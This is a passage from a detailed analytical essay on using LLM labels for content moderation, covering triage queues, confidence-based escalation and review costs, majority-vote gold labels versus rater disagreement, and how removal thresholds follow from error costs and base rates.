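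Asking a second LLM doesn't remove the need for a human check. On the 23 comparisons where users had a clear preference, Haiku and Gemini gave the same verdict every time, including the one they both got wrong. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) reports that in up to 28% of its comparisons, one system looked significantly better only when the analysis ignored the judges' shared errors.

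LLM labels can also distort pooled results other than rankings. Yue and Vance found that they distorted how toxicity appeared to change with depth in a reply thread.

### From rankings to review queues

Triage needs separate evidence because it ranks posts rather than classifiers. The best available evidence is from *Rating the Raters* (Sachdeva and Boudol, 2026), which used the same Measuring Hate Speech collection as Piot and colleagues but much stronger models. Nine LLMs, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered the human raters' ten questions about 5,990 comments. The questions ranged from whether a comment was disrespectful to whether it called for genocide. The LLMs' ranking of the comments correlated at 0.92 with the human ranking. That figure combines nine models' answers to ten questions, so a single model's yes-or-no answer would probably do worse.

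The models matched people less well on where to set the cutoff for hate. On 70 comments with more than 200 human ratings each, all nine LLMs reported signs of hate more readily than the median person. They also applied the overall "hate speech" label more broadly than their other answers suggested, but interpreted the questions about violence and genocide more literally. Automatic removal needs the right cutoff as well as the right order, whereas a reviewer who starts at the top of a queue needs only the order to be right.

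There is a theoretical reason to expect this difference. Suppose an LLM wrongly flags the same share of every kind of harmless post and misses the same share of every kind of violating post. *Noise tolerance of learning to rank under class-conditional label noise* (2022) explains that the best ordering a system could learn from those labels is then also the best ordering under correct labels, and only the threshold changes. If the LLM makes more mistakes on one community's slang, the guarantee no longer holds, and that community's harmless posts may crowd the top of the queue.

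Triage turns into deciding when reviewers can't finish the queue, because the posts near the bottom stay up without review. To keep the two separate, a platform needs enough reviewers to reach the serious cases and has to check some low-ranked posts at random.

### The published list of when not to use LLM labels

*Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues, 2026), a business strategy paper, lists situations where LLM labels are inappropriate. It recommends avoiding the labels in those situations, or using them only as advice under strict human oversight. The paper found that changes such as rewording a prompt or switching models could shift results by 12 to 85 percentage points.

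Their list starts with high-stakes assessments of individuals that call for human accountability, such as hiring and clinical diagnosis. Account bans and police reports fit that description, although Camuffo and colleagues don't discuss moderation. The other entries are culturally sensitive material, subjects that need more expertise than the model's training could supply, contested constructs (categories on which experts disagree for substantive reasons), and any task where the cost of errors exceeds the savings.

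Advice under strict human oversight is very close to triage, so the list supports this position's treatment of bans. But hate speech is a contested construct, so a strict reading of the list would also rule out using LLM labels as the answer key for a hate speech benchmark, which Piot and colleagues permit after a check. The difference may matter little for a rough comparison of classifiers, but if many companies rely on the benchmark, the way one model labels hate speech can become the standard for all of them.

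### What a stronger model would change

The models that Piot and colleagues used as labelers were weak even for 2025. They had about 8 to 12 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), which the researchers had compressed to 4 bits each to save computing power. The DeepSeek model had learned from a system that reasons before it answers, but it could produce only one word. The prompt also omitted the rule that merely offensive posts counted as harmless in HateXplain, which may explain some of Nemo's many false positives there.

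The kappas near zero therefore came from a cheap setup, and a better model with a written policy would remove much of the argument based on them. GPT-5-mini matched 86% of the human labels on the older texts that Becker and colleagues used, which gives a kappa of about 0.73. Those texts were machine-written and nearly half were hateful, so they were probably easier to label than a live feed. Even so, the case for limiting LLM labels can't rest on a claim that LLMs barely agree with people.

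Greater accuracy would also weaken the objection about harmful errors, at least for decisions a platform can quickly reverse. If a model wrongly hid very few posts and the platform restored them within minutes, the benefits could outweigh the harm.

People would still disagree with one another. Under Wong and colleagues' approximation, disagreement within a group limits how well anyone else can agree with its members. With human agreement at 0.50, as in Measuring Hate Speech, even a perfectly consistent model could reach a cross-kappa of only about 0.71 with individual raters. Human reviewers face the same limit, which is a reason to be cautious about any single verdict, whether from a person or a model.

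Shared errors might become a bigger problem as models improve. Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models were more likely to give the same wrong answers, even when they came from different companies. Better labels would leave fewer errors in a benchmark, but a larger share of those errors could favor classifiers that resemble the labeler.

The need for accountability would remain even if LLM labels were more accurate. A user whose account has been banned needs a person who can examine the case, give reasons and reverse the decision. Supporters of automation can answer that the company is responsible for its bans whatever tool it uses, and that a contractor who clears hundreds of posts a day is hardly accountable either. Human review does achieve little if the reviewer has no time to look at the case. But the company's responsibility helps the user only if someone there has the time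 and authority to correct a mistake. An appeal may be soon enough for a hidden post. A ban or police report may do harm before anyone reads the appeal, so a person has to review those cases before the company acts.

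## The case for automating clear cases and sending the rest to people

Most posts are easy to judge. An account that pastes the same casino link under 500 videos is clearly posting spam, and a photo of someone's lunch breaks no rules. Supporters of a middle position would use LLM labels to decide cases like these and have people review the rest, such as a reclaimed slur or a joke between friends. Unlike in triage, no person would review the clear cases. This approach therefore needs a reliable way to recognize them, and most of the dispute is about whether an LLM's confidence provides one.

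### Different duties for easy and hard cases

Huang (2025), in *Content moderation by LLM*, argues that accuracy alone is a poor measure of a moderation system. A platform limits what people can say without authority from an election or a constitution, so it needs legitimacy, which means giving users and the public good reason to accept its power. Correct decisions help, but for some posts people will never agree on which decision is correct. Judges disagree too, and by Huang's count, 26 of the 43 free speech cases that the US Supreme Court decided in the 20 years to June 2024 had a dissent.

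Huang therefore argues that in clear cases, a platform owes its users a fast, correct decision and openness about how the system works. In contested cases, it owes them reasons that address the facts and the rule, and a chance to take part, for example by commenting or appealing. A fast decision without reasons may be fine for casino spam, but it would fail the person who posted a disputed joke, even if most people agreed with the outcome.

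A case can be hard because the facts are complex, the rule is vague, several rules conflict, or the wording of a rule works against its purpose. Illingworth's video about the Cat in the Hat trend is hard for the last reason, because a ban on threats, read literally, also covers a warning that quotes them. A platform could also treat more cases as hard during an election or an ethnic conflict and send them to people.

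Huang proposes leaving the easy cases to older classifiers, which are faster and cheaper than LLMs. These classifiers would handle spam-like categories, while an LLM would screen contested ones such as hate speech and pass the uncertain posts to people. The LLM would also help reviewers find context and explain their decisions, and experts would handle the most important cases.

The objection about cost has weakened since then. *Two Uncertainties Are Not One* (Yadav, 2026) tested a "System One" model, a new commercial type that reads instructions like an LLM but returns a probability instead of text. It took about a tenth of a second and cost $0.000025 per comment, so labeling two billion short texts a day would cost about $50,000 a day. On a small set of 56 comments, its accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from that of 13 of the 14 leading LLMs tested.

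A larger problem is that an easy category can still have high stakes. Huang counts child sexual abuse material among the less controversial categories, because people agree on the rule and the detection tools are mature. But a wrong label in this category can lead to a police report. A platform therefore has to consider how much harm a mistake would do as well as how likely one is.

### How a system decides what to escalate

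In *LLM Performance Predictors*, Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026) built a system that accounts for both. Most of them work at Zefr, the company behind the earlier comparison of six models with professional reviewers.

The LLM first receives the content and a definition of the category, and must answer with a single digit: 0 for no, 1 for yes, 2 if the evidence is inconclusive, or 3 if the definition is inconclusive. A video with a missing transcript might get a 2, and a case that the policy doesn't cover might get a 3. The distinction is useful after escalation because a senior reviewer may be able to resolve a case marked 2, but only a policy change will settle future cases like those marked 3.

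The system then collects signs of confidence. Because the answer is one digit, the system can read the probability the LLM gave each alternative. If 1 had a probability of 55% and 0 had 43%, the top probability is low and the margin between them is only 12 points. The system also calculates entropy, which is higher when the probability is spread more evenly over the possible answers. It asks the LLM to state its confidence from 0 to 100, and records whether the answer was a 2 or a 3. Bachar and colleagues also tried having the LLMs reason step by step, but this raised their confidence without making it more accurate.

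A second, much simpler model uses these signs to estimate the probability that the LLM's label is right. This error predictor is a ridge regression, which gives each sign a weight and adds them up. It learns the weights from past labels whose correctness is known, and keeps them small to avoid overfitting. If the probability falls below a cutoff, the system sends the item to a person. Bachar and colleagues chose the cutoff that gave the lowest cost on data they had set aside.

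They tested the system on 1,680 English texts from OpenAI, labeled for hate, self-harm, sexual content and violence, and on Zefr's 1,500 short videos in 12 languages. Seven LLMs labeled the texts and nine labeled the videos. All were from the generation of GPT-4o and Gemini 2, far behind current models. They compared the system with simpler rules that escalated items using only the top probability, the margin or the entropy. Each text test set had about 900 labels, 150 of them wrong, and each video test set had about 300, 45 of them wrong.

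| LLM (texts) | Reported cost, best simple rule | Reported cost, error predictor | Labels the predictor escalated | Share of those that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | $132 | $38 | 148 | 71% |
| GPT-4o | $74 | $51 | 151 | 62% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | $69 | $45 | 212 | 58% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | $122 | $77 | 227 | 49% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | $74 | $41 | 162 | 67% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | $97 | $69 | 238 | 50% |
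| Qwen3-14B | $98 | $56 | 205 | 55% |

The last column can be calculated from the paper's F1 scores, its escalation counts and the 150 wrong labels in each test set, but does not appear in the paper.

On the texts, the error predictor cut the reported cost by 29% to 71% compared with the best simple rule. For most of the LLMs, it did this by sending far fewer correct labels to reviewers. On the videos, it cut the cost for GPT-4o mini from $37 to $22 but saved nothing for the two Qwen models or Llama.

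### When a review is worth its cost

Suppose a review costs R, an uncorrected error costs E, and the label has a probability p of being wrong. Trusting the label costs p × E on average. Escalating it costs R, assuming the reviewer is always right. The platform should therefore escalate when p × E is greater than R, or when **p > R/E**.

Bachar and colleagues set this ratio at about 0.64, so the rule would escalate a label only if the model's confidence in it were below 36%. It is odd to send a yes-or-no label to a reviewer at that point, because the opposite label would be more than 64% likely to be right and the platform could reverse the label without a review.

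The ratio is so high because of how costs are defined. The cost of a review is the reviewer's time multiplied by an hourly rate. The cost of an error is the revenue Zefr expects to lose when dissatisfied customers leave, and it does not include harm to the person who made the video. The prompt even gave the LLM the role of a chief marketing officer.

The cost formula in the paper also differs from the rule above:

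Cost = E × (missed errors) + (R − E) × (caught errors) + R × (correct labels escalated)

Bachar and colleagues describe this as the cost relative to trusting every label. On that measure, missed errors should add nothing, because they would have happened anyway. If the formula measured total cost instead, each caught error should add R, with no reduction for the avoided harm. The printed formula adds E for each missed error and also subtracts E for each caught one, so catching an error improves the result by 2E instead of E. This has the same effect on the cutoff as doubling E, so the formula would escalate labels with a confidence below 68% instead of 36%.

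The reported dollar figures can't be total costs either. Trusting all of GPT-4o mini's labels reportedly cost $127 for 150 errors, or about $0.85 per error. If a review costs 0.64 times as much as an error, each review would cost about $0.54. The 148 reviews alone would then cost about $80, more than twice the reported total of $38.

The last column of the table allows a simpler check. If a review costs 0.64 as much as an error, reviewing lowers the total cost only when more than 64% of the escalated labels are wrong. Only GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite meet this condition. With GPT-4o mini, the predictor missed 45 errors and sent 148 labels to review, for a total cost equal to about 140 errors. That is well below the cost of the best simple rule, about 245, but only slightly below the 150 for trusting every label. For the other five LLMs, and for all nine on the videos, trusting every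 label would have cost less than using the predictor.

A cutoff chosen to minimize total cost would escalate fewer labels and might do better. The paper reports that varying the ratio doesn't change its conclusions, but the supporting figures look wrong. With the same labels escalated, the cost should rise steadily as reviews become more expensive, but for GPT-4o mini it falls from 78 to 38 and then rises to 178.

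### When an error costs a hundred reviews

Suppose the label determines whether the platform bans a user, and an error costs 100 times as much as a review. Then R/E is 0.01, and the platform should escalate every label with confidence below 99%.

If one missed error counts as much as 100 reviews, the cutoff that Bachar and colleagues used for GPT-4o mini would be far too low. The 45 missed errors would count as much as 4,500 reviews, whereas having people check all of the roughly 900 labels would take only 900. The platform should have people check every label except those it can show are wrong less than 1% of the time.

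The two possible mistakes can also differ in severity. In one of Yadav's examples, a missed violation counts as ten times as bad as having a person review a post, and a wrongful removal as twice as bad. The policy with the least total expected harm is then to leave a post up if its chance of violating the rule is below 10%, remove it if the chance is above 50%, and escalate anything in between. If the penalty is a ban and a wrongful one counts as 100 times as bad as a review, the upper limit rises from 50% to 99%, so most of the posts that the platform would have removed automatically now go to a person.

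Some high-stakes decisions could still be automated if the model's confidence were calibrated even at 99%. The available results are well short of that. *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* (Mazzoni and Failla, 2026) measured how often a System One model called Jev was right when its confidence was at least 0.8. On Bluesky posts, 72% of its labels had confidence that high, and 94.3% of those were correct. On HateXplain, where Jev had to separate offensive posts from normal ones, 48% did, and only 74.9% of those were correct. The 5.7% error rate on Bluesky may be acceptable for hiding spam that the platform can restore, but it is more than five times the limit for a ban in the example above.

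Raising the confidence cutoff may not be enough, because confidence can be least reliable when it is highest. When the model Yadav tested gave a comment a 97% chance of being toxic, only 49% of human raters, on average, had called it toxic. All six general-purpose models in *Safety-Flag* were overconfident, but sending their least confident labels to people still reduced the remaining errors, by amounts that varied between models.

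Establishing that a group of labels is 99% accurate also takes a lot of data. A platform that checked 300 randomly chosen labels and found no errors could only just conclude, with 95% confidence, that the error rate was below 1%. It would need a separate sample for each combination of rule and language where it wanted to automate bans. That is feasible for a narrow and common type of post, such as copies of a known scam, but much harder for threats in a language with few users.

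Reviewers make mistakes too, so escalation pays only if the label's chance of error exceeds the reviewer's by more than R/E.

### The errors that nobody reviews

The main objection to this position is that if a system escalates only uncertain labels, reviewers never see the mistakes the LLM made with high confidence. Their workload can look reassuringly small while serious errors get through.

On Zefr's videos, for example, using the error predictor with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite instead of the best simple rule cut the number of reviews from 90 to 20, and Bachar and colleagues report that the cost fell by 22%. But the published scores imply that the number of errors caught also fell, from 30 of the 45 to 8.

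Some models make confident errors more often than others. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026) found that a MiniMax model had a confidence of at least 0.9 in 84% of its mistakes on a hate speech test. The GLM and DeepSeek models' confidence scores separated right labels from wrong ones much better. A platform therefore can't assume that an escalation system that works with one LLM will work with another.

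Using LLM labels as training data can spread the problem to other systems. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) compared hate speech classifiers trained on human labels with those trained on LLM labels. The classifiers trained on human labels made 2% to 14% of their errors with confidence above 0.9, compared with 11% to 39% for those trained on LLM labels. Some of the LLM-trained classifiers made fewer errors, but a smaller share of those errors would have reached a reviewer.

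Confidence can also miss the cases that Huang most wants people to decide. Huang suggests using an LLM's confidence to find hard cases, but warns that it may not match human disagreement. Across 142,658 comments, the uncertainty of Yadav's model was no better than chance at picking out the comments that most divided the raters. In one comment, the writer sarcastically thanked another commenter for showing that they lacked a functioning brain. The model gave a 96% chance that this was toxic, but only 59% of the raters agreed.

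Yadav partly remedied this by asking the model separately whether a comment was an insult, a threat, obscene and so on. Uncertainty across these answers was higher for the more contested of two comments about 75% of the time, where chance would give 50%. On a different dataset, about hate speech, the figure was only 52%. This uncertainty was also a poor guide to which mistakes would be serious, and the model's ordinary confidence worked better for that. A platform that wants to send contested cases to people and avoid serious errors may therefore need two separate signals.

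For hate speech, even the highest scores may not identify clear cases. Among the 0.5% of tweets that trained classifiers scored as most hateful, Tonneau and colleagues found that, on average, 38% were offensive but not hateful. Those classifiers were older than today's LLMs, but GPT-5.1 also had to flag many harmless tweets to catch most of the hateful ones.

Supporters of automation reply that a platform can check a random sample of the labels it trusts. Suppose it trusts a million labels a day and 5,000 of them are wrong. If people check 2,000 at random, they should find about ten errors, enough to estimate that the error rate is between 0.2% and 0.9%. If the rate is too high, the platform can raise the cutoff or stop automating that category. The sample can also reveal a type of confident mistake that the error predictor wasn't trained on.

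Random checks let the platform measure how often it is wrong, but the other 4,990 errors that day go uncorrected. The platform may reasonably accept such errors when they hide posts, but it would have to send bans to human reviewers, however confident the LLM is.

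## What counts as a correct label when people disagree

A platform that checks a random sample of its labels has to decide which are wrong, but two checkers may disagree about whether a joke is hateful, because that is partly a matter of opinion. For categories like hate speech, the gold label (the one treated as correct) usually comes from a vote, so a labeler's measured accuracy depends on who voted and what question they answered. Supporters of automation treat a mismatch with the vote as an error that better models will reduce. Critics reply that some posts have no single correct label.

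### Three reasons for a split vote

Raters may disagree because one of them was careless, because the rule is unclear, or because they hold different values.

Carelessness is the easiest source of disagreement to reduce. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, a study of hostility toward immigrants in German TikTok comments, hid instructions among the comments, telling raters which answers to select. It dropped one of its eight raters for failing one of three such checks, and another who passed the checks but agreed too little with the other raters. Low agreement can mean that a rater misunderstood the task or that the rater held an unusual view, so removing such raters may remove real disagreement.

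If the rule is unclear, rewriting it should help raters agree. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) independently labeled 100 texts from each of 14 political science studies. On one study's task, their agreement was about 0.27 by Krippendorff's alpha, which uses the same scale as kappa. They then wrote clearer definitions and rules for mixed cases for that task, relabeled its texts and reached 0.64. Writing the new rules together may have helped them agree, but most of the recent LLMs, which saw only the written rules, also moved closer to the human labels.

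Differences in values are harder to prove. Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026), in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, looked for them in HateXplain, one of the datasets Piot and colleagues used, where human kappa was only 0.51. Three raters had labeled each post hateful, offensive or normal and highlighted the words that justified their choice. When two raters split between "hateful" and "offensive", more than half of the words highlighted by either rater were highlighted by both in 58% of pairs, and some pairs had highlighted exactly the same words. If carelessness explained these splits, the raters should have highlighted different words.

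Careless reading therefore probably doesn't explain most of these disagreements. The rule may be unclear, since two raters can highlight the same slur but choose different labels only because nobody told them where "offensive" ends and "hateful" begins. A platform can test this by clarifying the rule and asking raters again. Any disagreement that remains is more likely to be about values.

### What a majority vote leaves out

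Suppose five raters judge a joke about a religious group, and three call it harmless while two call it hateful. By majority vote, the gold label is "harmless", the same as if all five had called it harmless. If the raters split the same way on 100 similar jokes, the minority view gets 40% of the votes but none of the labels. An LLM that calls every joke harmless then gets a perfect score, and one that calls every joke hateful gets zero.

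The verdict also depends on who happened to vote. If 40% of a large population would call the joke hateful, a random panel of five will have a "hateful" majority about 32% of the time. A panel of 101 would have one only about 2% of the time, so its verdict would be more stable, but it would also leave out the minority's view more often. *The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah and colleagues, 2026), a review of 346 papers, cites a case in which changing who sat on a jury of raters altered 14% of toxicity decisions.

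A model trained on majority labels learns which label most people chose, but not how many disagreed. For the joke, the training data would give "harmless" a probability of 100% instead of 60%, which pushes the model toward certainty. Muhumuza and colleagues trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, on HateXplain's majority labels. It matched the label on 80% of posts where annotators were unanimous and 58% of posts where they disagreed.

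On the split posts, the model chose a minority rater's label 29% of the time and the majority's label twice as often, the same ratio as in a 2-to-1 vote. The paper reports that the model chose the majority's label about 70% of the time, but its own accuracy figure implies a lower share. By that lower share, the model sided with the majority no more often than a randomly picked rater would have. The clearer problem was the model's confidence, which averaged 71% on the hateful-or-offensive posts it got wrong, compared with 50% on the errors of a version that learned each rater's labels separately and averaged the results.

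LLMs may lose minority views in a similar way, because developers often tune them on human preferences combined into a single score. Muhumuza and colleagues proposed this hypothesis but did not test it.

### Keeping the votes or writing a policy

Munir and colleagues take a perspectivist view, which treats disagreement as information to keep. A perspectivist would record the joke as a 60–40 split and train the model to predict that split. The platform could then treat the joke differently from one that everyone found harmless.

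When Muhumuza and colleagues trained BERT on vote shares, it was less confident in its errors but no more accurate on split posts. They count this as a failure to recover what the majority vote discarded. But they defined accuracy as matching the majority, so a model that represented the minority well would have scored badly. Comparing the predicted shares with the actual votes would have been a fairer test.

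Vote shares are also useful for estimating prevalence. Nakamura and colleagues suggest reporting a range, with ambiguous texts counted as negative for the low end and positive for the high end. If 100 of 1,000 posts clearly break a rule and another 80 are ambiguous, the estimate is 10% to 18%. A removal decision doesn't allow a range, because the post either stays up or comes down. Someone still has to decide how many "hateful" votes are enough to remove it, and whether the votes of the people the joke is about should count for more.

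A platform can reply that it never asked reviewers for their opinions. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (2021) distinguishes descriptive labeling, which records what different people believe, from prescriptive labeling, which asks everyone to apply one written view. Content moderation is its example of prescriptive labeling. *CoPE* (Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues, 2025) explains that platforms try to write rules that leave little to personal judgment because they mostly don't allow frontline reviewers to use discretion. The paper's method, Binocular Labeling, is meant to find and remove ambiguities in a policy. Chakrabarti and Willner work for the moderation vendor Zentropi, so they have a stake in the approach.

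Under a written policy, a majority of raters can be wrong. If the policy bans all jokes about religious groups, such a joke violates it even if most raters find the joke acceptable. A written policy makes labels more consistent, but it moves the disagreement to the people who write the policy. Exact rules can also produce consistent mistakes, such as when a ban on threats covers a video that warns about them.

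LLMs seem to apply written rules about as consistently as people do. Nakamura and colleagues also had 13 LLMs label the texts from all 14 studies. On the seven tasks where people agreed most, their average agreement with one another, measured by alpha, was 0.61. Every LLM except the oldest had an average alpha with the people between 0.47 and 0.64. The LLMs disagreed with one another mostly on texts that had also divided the people. A mismatch with one person's label is therefore weak evidence that an LLM is wrong.

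### Three criteria for the same text

A written policy settles a case only if the labeler applies that policy instead of a general idea of harm. Zhang, Peng and Loftin (2026), in *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation*, tested this with three separate criteria:

- **Wording:** a text is unsafe if offensive or otherwise sensitive expressions are explicit, repeated, severe or dominant.
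- **Intent:** a text is unsafe if its author expresses, endorses or encourages harmful behavior.
- **Facilitation:** a text is unsafe if it gives practical help, such as instructions or details that someone could imitate.

The question "how do I kill a person and get away with it?" is unsafe when judged by its intent but safe under the facilitation criterion, because it asks for instructions without giving any. Llama 3.1 70B labeled it unsafe under both criteria.

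Zhang and colleagues had four models apply one criterion at a time to texts from four moderation datasets. They also scored the models against the datasets' original labels, which mix several kinds of harm into one verdict. The models did worst on Toxic-Chat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots.

| Model (Toxic-Chat) | Accuracy, mixed labels | Accuracy, wording | Accuracy, intent | Accuracy, facilitation | Both labels right when intent and facilitation conflict |
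|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 90% | 82% | 55% | 63% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 91% | 90% | 69% | 63% | 17% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 92% | 64% | 68% | 64% | 6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 94% | 86% | 62% | 63% | 15% |

In the last column, guessing each label by coin flip would get both right 25% of the time. The models did worse because they often gave the same label under both criteria. On the other three datasets, they got both labels right in 22% to 53% of these conflicts.

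High accuracy on a single criterion can also be misleading. On Civil Comments, a set of online comments, GPT-5.2 judged intent correctly in 91% of cases but found only 33% of the comments that were unsafe because of their intent. Under the wording criterion, the models tended instead to flag mild, joking or quoted language that the criterion allowed.

The reference labels came from another LLM, GPT-4.1, which scored each text from 0 to 10 on six features: sensitive wording, harmful themes, the writer's approval, step-by-step instructions, vivid detail and the writer's distance from the subject. Fixed formulas turned the scores into labels. For example, a text was labeled unsafe for its intent if it scored above 3 for both harmful themes and approval, and its approval score was more than 2 points above its distance score. Changing these cutoffs left the main results much the same.

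Five people with research backgrounds in language processing checked 200 texts, chosen to include many conflicts. Their majority verdict matched the reference on 82% of the texts for wording, 84% for intent and 98% for facilitation. They agreed with one another less often (70%, 71% and 83%), but the two sets of figures aren't directly comparable. An "uncertain" answer from one person and a verdict from another counted as a disagreement, while the comparison with the reference left out texts with an "uncertain" or tied majority.

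The facilitation formula also looks too broad. A text on a harmful theme could count as facilitation just for being vivid, even without instructions, so a graphic news report might count as unsafe. Given the human check, bad reference labels probably don't explain all of the failures, but the exact scores are uncertain. A high score on mixed labels is poor evidence that a model will follow a policy that treats threats and instructions differently.

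### Definitions that don't match the policy

A model can also give wrong labels while closely following its definition, if the platform meant to use a different one. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind AI Labels* (Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez, 2026) explains that "You are awful at this" may be toxic under a game's rules against disruptive behavior without being hate speech.

In *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability* (2026), the same three Caltech researchers had nine LLMs label posts from five toxicity datasets, sometimes with a definition borrowed from another dataset. With narrow definitions of hate speech, the share of posts the models flagged was 7 to 12 percentage points too low. With the two broadest definitions of toxicity, it was 9 to 13 points too high. The models' average stated confidence was between 85% and 91% throughout, so a platform that escalates only low-confidence labels would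 get no warning that it had put the wrong policy in the prompt.

A better model would not necessarily solve this problem. The study used old models, such as Llama 3.1 and GPT-4o mini, and newer ones may follow definitions more closely. But a model's stated confidence refers to its answer under the instructions it was given, so even a model that followed instructions perfectly would apply the wrong policy as confidently as the right one.

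Definitions, examples and other prompt changes fixed only 34.8% of the errors that the models made when given just the name of the category, and only 20.8% of those made with more than 90% confidence. One borrowed definition gave slightly higher accuracy than the datasets' own definitions, 82.6% against 82.0%. Casanova and colleagues suggest that the human labels may sometimes fit another definition better than the official one.

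### Hostility toward immigrants on TikTok

The TikTok study tested a clearer rule on a live political dispute, using comments from the accounts of six German parties. In a trial, ten raters were asked only whether a comment was anti-immigrant, and their kappa was just 0.175. The researchers then split the question in two: whether the comment referred to immigrants or immigration policy, and whether it portrayed immigrants negatively. They counted a comment as anti-immigrant only if both answers were yes. Six new raters reached an alpha of 0.49 on 200 comments, although some of the improvement may have come from the change of raters.

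People still disagreed most about the comments that a platform would act on. On those 200 comments, the six raters all agreed on 63% of the comments that most of them labeled "not anti-immigrant", but on only 30% of those that most labeled "anti-immigrant". Average agreement was 90% for the first group and 81% for the second. For another 950 comments with three raters each, the paper reports that raters were unanimous on 96% of the first group and 89% of the second. Those figures must be wrong, because the paper also reports that only 67% of all 1,200 comments had a unanimous label.

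One commenter wrote that the far-right party AfD "is against criminal Ukrainians". All six raters agreed that this referred to immigrants, but they split 4 to 2 on whether it portrayed them negatively. The gold label became "anti-immigrant", and GPT-5.2 gave the same label.

Splitting the question also helped GPT-5.2. With a single question, it labeled comments about welfare and economic competition anti-immigrant 29 percentage points more often than people did, and the gap fell below 1 point with two questions. On the small group of comments about border control, the gap was still 49 points for GPT-5.2 and 55 for the open model Qwen3.5. The researchers think the models label comments anti-immigrant when they combine border vocabulary with negative language, whatever the commenter's position. Across 5,000 comments, people confirmed only 61% of GPT-5.2's anti-immigrant labels, though most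 of the comments had one human rater.

An independent expert then labeled 120 of the comments without seeing the raters' labels. The expert agreed with the human majority on 88% and with Qwen3.5 on 76%. In 26 of the 29 disagreements with Qwen3.5, the model had flagged a comment that the expert had not. Some of these comments took a restrictive position on immigration without clearly disparaging immigrants. The expert agreed with the human majority on 96% of the unanimous comments but only 72% of the split ones, so the expert's labels didn't settle the contested cases.

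LLM labels still worked well as training data. For three of the four base models, classifiers trained on about 24,800 GPT-5.2 labels ($28) beat those trained on 3,800 human labels ($316). The ranking was the same when the researchers accounted for how the raters had split. But a better average doesn't help people whose criticism of border policy is wrongly removed, and the overall agreement figures that Nakamura and colleagues report would not reveal errors that fall mostly on one side of a debate.

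### Agreement and validity

*Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) argues that researchers rely too heavily on agreement with human labels to defend LLM judges, which are LLMs that evaluate or label text. A measurement is reliable if repeating it gives the same result, and valid if it measures what it is supposed to. A bathroom scale that always reads two kilos too high is reliable but not valid. If human labels come from vague instructions, an LLM that reproduces those labels may reproduce their faults.

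*Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026), a study of harmful posts about US elections, treated the majority vote of three crowd workers as the correct label. LLM votes matched it well for clearly defined categories but less well for satire. Either the LLMs or the crowd workers may have failed to recognize satire, or the definition of satire may have been unclear.

Chehbouni and colleagues also warn that LLM judges tend to merge separate criteria, a problem Zhang and colleagues later found in moderation. LLMs also tend to agree with one another more than people do, so replacing human raters with LLMs can make hate speech labels look more certain while removing disagreement that a platform should know about.

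These criticisms also apply to human labels, so they don't by themselves favor human decisions. Nakamura and colleagues see little reason to prefer one person's label to an LLM's when careful people disagree about the same text. But a platform can't justify removals with a single agreement score. It can reasonably count a label as an error if careful raters agree on a different one. If they still disagree once the rule is clear, the platform has to defend the rule itself, because a larger vote would not prove that the outvoted raters had misread the post.

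## How the choice of threshold changes the decisions

Even when everyone agrees on a rule, a platform has to decide how likely a violation must be before it removes a post. With the same rule and model, removing posts at 50% is a very different policy from removing them at 90%. The right threshold depends on how bad it is to remove a permitted post and how bad it is to leave up a violating one, and it works only if a score of 0.9 means a 90% chance of a violation.

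### Deriving the threshold from the costs

Let p be the probability that a post breaks the rule, W the cost of removing a harmless post, and M the cost of leaving a violating post up. Removing the post is a mistake with probability 1 − p, so it costs (1 − p) × W on average. Leaving it up costs p × M on average. Removal is the better choice when p × M is greater than (1 − p) × W, which is the same as:

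**p > W / (W + M)**

If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. If missing a threat is four times as bad as removing a harmless post, the threshold falls to 20%. If a wrongful ban is 99 times as bad as a missed violation, it rises to 99%. The formula covers only the choice between acting and doing nothing, so a platform that can also escalate needs the two limits described earlier.

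The formula doesn't determine the values of W and M. The target of a threat and a comedian whose joke the same filter removed would probably choose different values, so the threshold depends partly on whose harm the platform takes more seriously.

Overconfident scores lead to bad decisions even if the platform weighs the two kinds of error correctly. Suppose a missed violation does 1 unit of harm and a wrongful removal does 4, which puts the threshold for removal at 0.8. A post scores 0.9, so the platform removes it. But if only 60% of posts with that score break the rule, removing one does 0.4 × 4 = 1.6 units of harm on average, more than twice the 0.6 units from leaving it up.

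### Why most flags can be wrong

Suppose a platform checks a million posts, of which 1% break a rule. At a low threshold, its labeler catches 90% of the violations and wrongly flags 2% of the harmless posts. At a higher threshold, it catches 80% and wrongly flags 0.5%. The table shows the results for both thresholds when 1% of the posts break the rule and when only 0.1% do.

| Posts that violate | Threshold | Violations caught | Harmless posts flagged | Precision |
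|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Low | 9,000 | 19,800 | 31% |
| 1% | High | 8,000 | 4,950 | 62% |
| 0.1% | Low | 900 | 19,980 | 4% |
| 0.1% | High | 800 | 4,995 | 14% |

When 1% of posts violate the rule, raising the threshold spares 14,850 harmless posts from removal but lets through another 1,000 violations. The higher threshold is better unless a missed violation is more than about 15 times as bad as a wrongful removal. When 0.1% of posts violate the rule, that ratio rises to about 150. A platform may therefore need a different threshold for each rule, even if it uses the same model and weighs the two kinds of mistake the same way.

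The Bluesky test by Majumdar and colleagues shows the effect on real posts. In one set of 1,000 posts that Bluesky had already labeled, human annotators judged 84% to be violations. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 had a precision of 87% on this set, although the published scores imply that it wrongly flagged about three quarters of the harmless posts. On random posts, it wrongly flagged less than 4% of the harmless ones, but its precision was only 31% because 2.7% of the posts were violations.

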